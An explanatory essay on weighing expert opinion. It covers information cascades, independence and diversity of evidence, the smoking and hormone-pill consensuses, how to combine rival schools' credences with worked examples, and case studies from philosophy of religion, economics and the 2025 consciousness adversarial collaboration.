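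If the first two experts both say "yes", the third should say "yes" too, even if her own evidence favors "no", because she has two pieces of evidence against one. The fourth knows that the third would have said "yes" whatever her own evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position. From then on everyone says "yes". If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

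If experts answer in turn after hearing the earlier answers, and each one's own evidence is right 60% of the time, the first two will both be right with probability 0.36 and both be wrong with probability 0.16. When the first two agree, everyone after them follows their answer. When they disagree, the process starts again with the next two, so the group will eventually settle on the wrong answer with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. If 101 experts had voted on their own evidence before hearing from anyone else, the majority would have been wrong about 2% of the time. Each expert who follows the earlier answers improves her own chance of being right, but later experts never learn what her evidence was.

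Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory in 1997. Students were paid for correctly guessing which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from, and after seeing others' guesses they often guessed against the evidence from their own draw. Unlike these students, scientists publish their data as well as their conclusions. But a researcher who cites a paper without reading it, or accepts a claim because two respected teams do, passes on only the conclusion.

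Cascades are also fragile. In the example, the odds in favour of the group's answer never rise above 2.25 to 1, however many experts join. One expert with stronger evidence on the other side should disagree with the group, and everyone who knows why can then reconsider. If a consensus has lasted through several strong, well-publicised studies that could have gone against it, it is probably not a cascade. An outsider who can question experts should ask for their opinions before they have heard one another's, and ask what evidence each has seen.

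### What makes a consensus good evidence

Experts who never talk to one another would avoid cascades but miss each other's corrections. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises a purported proof by Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable when experts have decided for themselves. Dellsén compared two groups, one more independent than the other, and assumed that they were equally likely to agree on a true claim. Since dependent experts agree more often in general, this implies that they agree more often on false claims. Wright points out that if both groups were instead assumed equally likely to agree on a false claim, the dependent group's agreement would be more reliable.

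Discussion among experts could make their agreement stronger or weaker evidence. Suppose the probability that every member of a committee endorses a claim is 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, a ratio of 5. If members explain the evidence to one another, and this raises the first probability to 0.8 without changing the second, the ratio rises to 8 and their agreement becomes stronger evidence. If members instead give way to a forceful chair, and both probabilities rise to 0.8, their agreement is no longer evidence for the claim. Wright mentions that expert commissions in Norway and Sweden can come under pressure to agree because governments and the public take a united report more seriously.

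Wright argues that a group makes fewer mistakes when its members can criticize a claim in many different ways. Ten identical experts who each decide alone have only checked the same evidence ten times. In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller had similarly argued that a consensus probably rests on knowledge if the experts mean the same thing by their words, share standards of evidence, have evidence from a variety of methods, and are socially varied, for example in their politics and employers. In 2019 the historian Naomi Oreskes argued that people should trust scientific claims that have survived criticism by a diverse community open to challenge.

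Agreement among studies is stronger evidence when they use different methods, because different methods tend to go wrong for different reasons. If 100 studies use one method and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much evidence as 4.8 independent studies. If 50 of them use another method, and errors in one method are unrelated to errors in the other, the 100 provide as much evidence as about 9.3. Having different funders helps in the same way, since a company and a cancer charity are unlikely to want the same false answer. Agreement also means more when researchers are free to disagree, because otherwise they will seem to agree whether or not the claim is true.

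### Smoking and hormone pills

The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer met these conditions well by 1964, when a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General endorsed it. In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had found that lung cancer patients were more likely than other patients to have smoked. Patients might have misremembered their habits, so researchers then recorded the smoking habits of healthy people, about 40,000 British doctors and 188,000 American men, and waited to see who fell ill. Other researchers produced tumours by painting tobacco tar on mice. A mistake that could spoil one of these methods would not have spoiled the others.

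The British government and an American cancer charity paid for much of this work, while tobacco companies spent heavily looking for other explanations. The Surgeon General let the industry veto candidates for the committee, and about half of its ten members smoked. Experts could also dissent, as R. A. Fisher did when he argued that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Fisher was probably the most famous statistician of the time and a paid consultant to the industry. Nobody found such a gene, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, because smokers had about nine times the risk.

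A weaker consensus held that hormone pills protect women from heart disease after menopause. In 1992 a review estimated that they reduced the risk by about 35%, and the American College of Physicians advised that women at high risk of heart disease were likely to benefit. Many teams had found lower risks among women who took hormones, but nearly all had used the same method, comparing women who chose to take the pills with women who did not. Women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier to begin with, so the studies could all be wrong for the same reason. One team had found in 1987 that hormone users were also less likely to die from accidents, suicide and murder, which the pills could hardly have prevented.

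The studies of hormone therapy varied more in who funded them than in their methods. Public money paid for some of the largest, but the drug company Wyeth, which made the leading hormone pill, also paid a firm to draft review articles for academics to sign. Researchers who doubted that hormones protected the heart could say so, and eventually got the money to test it. In 1998, a randomised trial funded by Wyeth found no overall benefit in 2,763 women who already had heart disease. In 2002, a publicly funded trial of 16,608 mostly healthy women found about 29% more heart attacks and deaths from heart disease among those taking a common combination of hormones than among those taking a placebo.

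Specialists still disagree about whether women who start hormones soon after menopause get some protection, so the old consensus may have been partly right. But anyone who asked researchers in 1992 how they knew could have seen its weakness, because almost all of them would have described the same kind of study.

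## How to weigh the beliefs of rival schools

In 1992 nearly every specialist would have given an outsider much the same answer about hormone pills and heart disease. In other fields the experts divide into schools, and an outsider hears two or three answers, each from competent people. Siding with the largest school is risky because a school can grow for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, such as having more jobs to offer.

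Some philosophers think that outsiders cannot use experts in a field with rival schools, because the experts usually also disagree about how to tell who is right. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, thinks this problem is worst for people who must pick one school and accept whatever it teaches. Someone who treats experts as advisers can listen to several schools and give each some weight. Rival schools also agree on a lot. For example, people on both sides of the abortion debate mostly accept that it depends on questions such as the mother's rights and whether a fetus is a person. An outsider can usually start from what every school accepts and weigh only the disputed claims.

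### A procedure

One way to do the weighing is as follows:

1. List the schools that have a serious answer, and write down how likely each thinks the claim is.
2. Treat each school as roughly one source, however many members it has.
3. Ask how its members came to belong to it.
4. Give a school less weight if its members gain from its answer.
5. Give a school more weight if its past predictions came true.
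6. Combine the schools' credences.
7. Keep some credence back in case every school is wrong.

Members of a school make some discoveries independently, so treating them as one source gives their beliefs slightly too little weight. But counting each member as a separate source would be a much larger error, because experts whose errors are correlated add little to one another's evidence.

Suppose three schools of economists disagree about whether a tax cut would raise employment. The first has a credence of 0.9 that it would, the second 0.6 and the third 0.2. A reader who knows nothing else about them starts with equal weights, then learns that a similar tax cut abroad did raise employment. The schools had put the chance of that result at 75%, 45% and 30%. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies each school's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that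 they add up to 1. The new weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The third school keeps a fair share of the reader's belief, because events with a 30% chance often happen. A school's record is also harder to establish than a single forecaster's, since its members may have predicted different things and tend to remember the ones who were right. The reader should look for predictions that the school's leading members published before the event.

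### Two ways to combine the answers

The simplest rule is a weighted average of the credences:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.67

Another rule averages the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds.

| School | Weight | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.94. Turning this back into odds gives about 2.57 to 1, a credence of 0.72.

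The rules give different answers because they measure the distance between opinions differently. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 is a small step in credence but a large one in odds, from 9 to 99. If the first school became that confident, the ordinary average would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.72, while the log-odds rule would go from 0.72 to 0.89. Under the log-odds rule, a school that was completely certain would determine the result by itself, however little weight it had. Giving extreme confidence this much influence is reasonable if schools become nearly certain only when they have overwhelming evidence. But Tetlock's political experts sometimes called events impossible that later happened.

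The ordinary average makes most sense if a school's weight is the chance that it is the one to trust. The reader then finds the chance that the claim is true by multiplying each school's credence by its weight and adding the results. With fixed weights, however, the answer can depend on whether the reader averages before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose everyone agrees that a new study supports the tax cut with a likelihood ratio of 4. The schools' credences rise to 0.97, 0.86 and 0.50, and their weighted average is 0.84. If the reader instead averages the original credences to get 0.67 and then applies the ratio, the result is 0.89. Averaging the updated credences also gives 0.89 if the reader first shifts weight towards the schools that had thought the study's result more likely. The log-odds rule gives 0.91 in either order without any change of weights.

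Neither rule can make a reader more confident than the most confident school. If three schools each started from even odds and reached 70% confidence using entirely separate evidence, a reader should be about 93% confident. If they all used the same evidence, the reader should be 70% confident. Real schools usually share some of their evidence, so both rules are a little too cautious when schools agree.

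For most readers, the weights matter more than the rule. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the first school to the third lowers the ordinary average from 0.67 to 0.60, a bigger change than switching rules makes. The ordinary average is probably the safer choice for a non-expert, who can rarely tell whether a school's high confidence is justified.

The reader should then allow for the possibility that none of the schools understands the question. If the reader gives this a 20% chance, and would in that case give the tax cut a 50% chance of working, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.64 (0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.5). The adjustment is small here, but it can matter a great deal when the schools offer rival explanations. In the early 1980s, someone who split all their confidence between acid and stress as the cause of stomach ulcers would have given no chance to bacteria, which turned out to be a major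 cause.

### What counts as one school

With equal weights, the ordinary average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.57. Now suppose that the first school splits in two over how to measure unemployment, though both halves still agree about the tax cut. A reader who counts four schools will get (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.65, even though nobody has learned anything new about taxes. The log-odds rule has the same problem, as its answer rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Anyone who draws up the list of schools can therefore raise or lower the result by splitting the schools they like and combining the ones they don't.

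The remedy is to give weight to families of schools first, then divide each family's weight among its branches. If the first school had a weight of 0.5, its two branches get 0.25 each and the average stays at 0.67.

To decide whether two branches belong to the same family, it helps to ask whether a single mistake could make both wrong. Branches that rely on the same employment figures are still close to one source, but if one has since collected its own data, it deserves some extra weight. By the formula for correlated experts, two branches whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.33 independent sources. Counting them that way, with the other schools worth 1 each, gives an average of 0.60, compared with 0.57 if the branches count as one school and 0.65 if they count as two. Nobody can measure such a correlation exactly, but a rough guess is better than counting every named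 school as a separate source.

### How people come to belong to a school

The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that are true because of how the world is, while most Harvard students rejected it. Both groups had heard clever arguments, but many students would presumably have held the opposite view if they had gone to the other university. The number of people in each group is therefore poor evidence for or against the distinction.

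Belief in God is a better-documented case. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed 931 professional philosophers in 2009 for the first PhilPapers survey. Of the philosophers of religion, 72.3% were theists, compared with 11.6% of the other philosophers (De Cruz 2018, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*). Only 47 of the 931 were philosophers of religion, but two later surveys with more of them also found a large gap. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67% of all philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% theism. Among philosophers of religion, 69.5% favoured theism, according to the blog post *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think*.

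A believer can say that those who have studied the arguments for God's existence most closely find them convincing. An atheist can reply that believers are more likely to take up the subject. If study causes the belief, many of the theists in the field should be former unbelievers, whereas if selection explains it, most should have believed before they entered the field.

De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about their own histories and analysed 139 replies. Of the respondents, 43.9% gave religious upbringing or identity as a reason for entering the field. Of the 85 theists, 11 had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been believers. If nobody else among these 118 people changed sides, 86 started as believers and 85 ended as believers. Selection into the field therefore seems to explain nearly all of the high proportion of theists in this group.

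The same figures also give some support to the other side. About a third of those who started as unbelievers came to believe (11 of 32), while only a seventh of those who started as believers stopped (12 of 86). But an atheist who finds the arguments for God feeble will probably specialise in something else and never receive the questionnaire, while one who finds them convincing may stay. De Cruz also recruited volunteers through a mailing list and blogs, and some of them had changed their minds before they specialised. A better test would follow students from before their first philosophy course, including those who later dropped the subject.

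Selection may affect the whole profession too. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think* argues that undergraduates often find philosophy hostile to religion, so religious students are less likely to continue. The post gives no figures for this, but if it is right, the 67% who favour atheism partly reflects who stayed in the field. An outsider should not change their view much because of either percentage.

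People can join a school because of their upbringing and still be right. De Cruz uses the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that learning about such an influence should lower people's confidence only if it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. On this principle, Christians who became philosophers of religion because of their faith need not give it up when they learn that many colleagues did the same. For an outsider, though, if most people who enter a field already hold a view, and would hold it whether or not it was true, the number of members who hold it is almost no evidence that it is true. The outsider would do better to ask what arguments changed the minds of people who started on the other side.

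*Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion* argues that work in the field is too partisan and too narrow because many of its members suffer from cognitive biases and group influence. De Cruz thinks the worry about prejudice is somewhat exaggerated, since only 18% of the philosophers surveyed reported little or no change in their religious beliefs over time. But people are not always good judges of their own open-mindedness. De Cruz takes the narrowness more seriously. The sample included 80 Christians, four Jews and one Muslim. Philosophers in the field mostly compare Christian or generic theism with atheism, and have barely examined Jain or Mormon ideas, for example. A reader who divided all their credence between the two main schools would ignore many views that nobody in the field has properly tested.

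### Whether a whole field is sound

If the whole field is unreliable, weighing its schools carefully won't help much. *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, a 2011 post on the reasoning forum LessWrong, offers outsiders two rules of thumb.

The first test is to ask whether the field has "low-hanging fruit", meaning research problems that are both interesting and doable. Capable people can build careers on honest work when such problems exist. If there are none, they will seldom announce that the field is stuck and look for other jobs. The author expects them to keep producing work that looks like science but is increasingly pointless.

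The second test is to ask whether anyone has an ideological or financial stake in the answers. The author thinks failing this test is worse than failing the first, because a field with no doable problems usually still has a sound core, while an ideological one may not. The table gives the author's verdicts on several fields.

| Field | Doable problems? | Ideology or money at stake? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
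| Parts of theoretical physics | Perhaps few | Not mentioned | Possibly at a dead end |
| Intelligence research | Many | Yes | Much nonsense in good journals |
| Nutrition | Few | A little | Mostly nonsense, with a few gems |
| Macroeconomics | Few | Yes | Very bad |
| Climate science | Unclear | Yes | Undecided |

The evidence for physics is the Bogdanoff brothers, who earned doctorates and published papers in reputable journals, though several physicists could not tell the papers from nonsense. One case is weak evidence of how common such papers are. The author also gives an exception to the first rule. Historical linguists have no good way to date the oldest language families, but they firmly reject the unsound methods that other people use.

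The author could not think of any ideologically charged field that was reliably sound. Commenters suggested AIDS research, vaccines and evolutionary biology. Smoking research is another good example, despite the tobacco industry's money.

The author thought outsiders should not dismiss critics of mainstream climate science out of hand. A commenter called waveman had once been sceptical too, suspecting that researchers exaggerated the problem to get funding. Waveman, who knew physics, looked into four of the sceptics' favourite topics: the accuracy of the temperature record, natural causes of the recent warming, whether carbon dioxide already absorbs all the heat it can, and whether nature quickly removes what people emit. Waveman judged that the mainstream researchers won "6-0 6-0 6-0". The author replied that the complaint was mainly about far-fetched papers that link climate change to one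 thing or another. Both could be right, since a field can have sound central findings and still produce weak papers on a fashionable topic.

Readers have to take one person's report on trust, but Waveman's method is good. Researchers and oil companies both had a stake in this case, and the rules of thumb could show only that the field was under pressure, not whether the pressure had distorted the mainstream or its critics. Waveman answered that question by checking a few specific claims.

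Even when a field fails both tests, its critics may be less reliable than its mainstream. If mainstream claims are right 95% of the time in a calm field and 75% of the time in a charged one, a reader should be noticeably less sure of a mainstream claim in the charged field but still believe it, because all the rival answers together have only a 25% chance of being right. A bad result on these tests should make the reader give more weight to the possibility that every school is wrong, but it isn't a reason to join the most vocal critics.

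### How far schools divide economists

Economists are often said to belong to two camps. "Freshwater" departments such as Chicago's have a reputation for trusting markets, and "saltwater" departments near the coasts, such as Harvard's and MIT's, for wanting more government intervention. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) tested whether economists divide this way, using a panel from seven leading American departments. Organisers at the University of Chicago's business school regularly sent the panel a statement about policy and asked whether members agreed.

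Gordon and Dahl found that across 80 questions, only 6% of answers went against the consensus, and on 32 questions nobody disagreed with it. Economists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to agree with one another than with anyone else. Gordon and Dahl also picked out questions on which a believer in free markets might differ from someone worried about inequality or market failure. They found no sign that some economists consistently gave the free-market answer and others the opposite.

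Their definition of consensus was generous. When asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012, 41% of the panel were uncertain and 54% disagreed. This counted as a consensus because nobody said they would. Under a stricter definition that treated "uncertain" and "disagree" as different answers, 30% of answers differed from the most common one.

Disagreement depended heavily on how much research existed. Questions with a large academic literature drew 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers than questions with none, and 8 points fewer answers against the consensus. The panel split most evenly on whether cheap gas from fracking would greatly increase American exports of goods, a question with little research behind it and no obvious link to party politics. Gordon and Dahl conclude that economists' prior opinions matter mainly where evidence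 is thin.

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, reanalysed the panel with more questions and reached a different conclusion. They used a statistical method that looks for patterns across many answers, and found a spectrum from favouring markets to favouring government. An economist's position on it was related to their department and political party, and economists with similar networks of co-authors tended to be close together. But the economists did not form separate factions, since many were in the middle.

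These findings are compatible, because two economists can agree on 90 questions out of 100 even if their politics predict how each will answer the other ten. Van Gunten and colleagues also point out that many of the panel's questions had textbook answers, such as those on the benefits of free trade, and that the rate of agreement depends on the choice of questions. Van Gunten's later paper, *Mapping economists’ belief spaces using survey data* (2023), found the same combination of fairly high agreement and ideological alignment in a representative survey.

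Economists look more divided to people who follow only the politically active ones. *Devided we stand* (2023) studied economists who signed petitions and argues that they divide much as American political parties do. Signers are likely to have stronger political views than their colleagues. Gordon and Dahl also note that journalists like to pair economists with opposing views. Before weighing rival schools, a reader should therefore check that they really disagree about the particular question. If the question is well studied, the schools may give the same answer. If it concerns a new, little-studied policy, the reader should find out which way an economist usually leans.

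None of these studies tested whether the economists were right. The LessWrong author complained that macroeconomists lack sound methods, and people who share unsound methods can agree with one another.

### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

Rival schools can avoid testing each other's theories for decades by running experiments that suit their own. In an adversarial collaboration, they agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side's theory. One of the largest so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience, and *Nature* published the results in 2025.

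According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the front of the brain playing a major part. According to integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi proposed, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters expect to find the physical basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

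Supporters of both theories worked out the predictions with neutral researchers, who registered them before running the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the brain.

| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
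|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what a person sees? | The front of the brain as well as the back | The back, with nothing gained by adding the front | Both revealed the type of image, but only the back clearly revealed which way it faced |
| What happens while the image stays on? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | Lasting activity at the back, and almost no burst at the front when the image disappeared |
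| Which areas synchronise? | The front and back, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Some brief synchrony between front and back, but no lasting synchrony at the back |

Both theories therefore failed an important test. Integrated information theory requires areas at the back of the brain to work together for as long as an experience lasts, but the researchers did not find the synchrony its supporters had expected. Workspace theory requires the front of the brain to update when an experience changes, but it mostly did not update when the image vanished.

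Both schools kept their theories. Tononi's side emphasised the lasting activity at the back of the brain, and suggested that the electrodes had been in too few places to detect the synchrony. Dehaene's side emphasised the information at the front, and suggested that participants might not have attended to the image's disappearance. Either explanation could be correct, and new experiments can test both. But both schools had approved the experiment beforehand, so a reader should still count the failed predictions against them.

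The reaction outside the experiment was angrier. In September 2023, after the researchers announced their first results, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the experiment tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central ideas. Some of the signatories favoured rival theories, but the objection deserves an answer regardless. Most theories would predict activity at the back of the brain while someone looks at a picture, because the main visual areas are there. A successful prediction is a reason to give a school more weight only if its rivals thought the result less likely.

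When two rival theories both fail, other possibilities should gain weight. Suppose a reader began with a weight of 0.4 on workspace theory, 0.2 on integrated information theory and 0.4 on neither being right. If the observed mix of results had a 10% chance under each theory and a 30% chance if neither was right, the new weights are about 0.22, 0.11 and 0.67. A reader who had considered only the two theories would have started with weights of 0.67 and 0.33 and ended with the same ones, even though both theories had done badly.

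In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who later became a leading supporter of integrated information theory, bet David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded the bet in June 2023, at the event where the researchers announced their first results.
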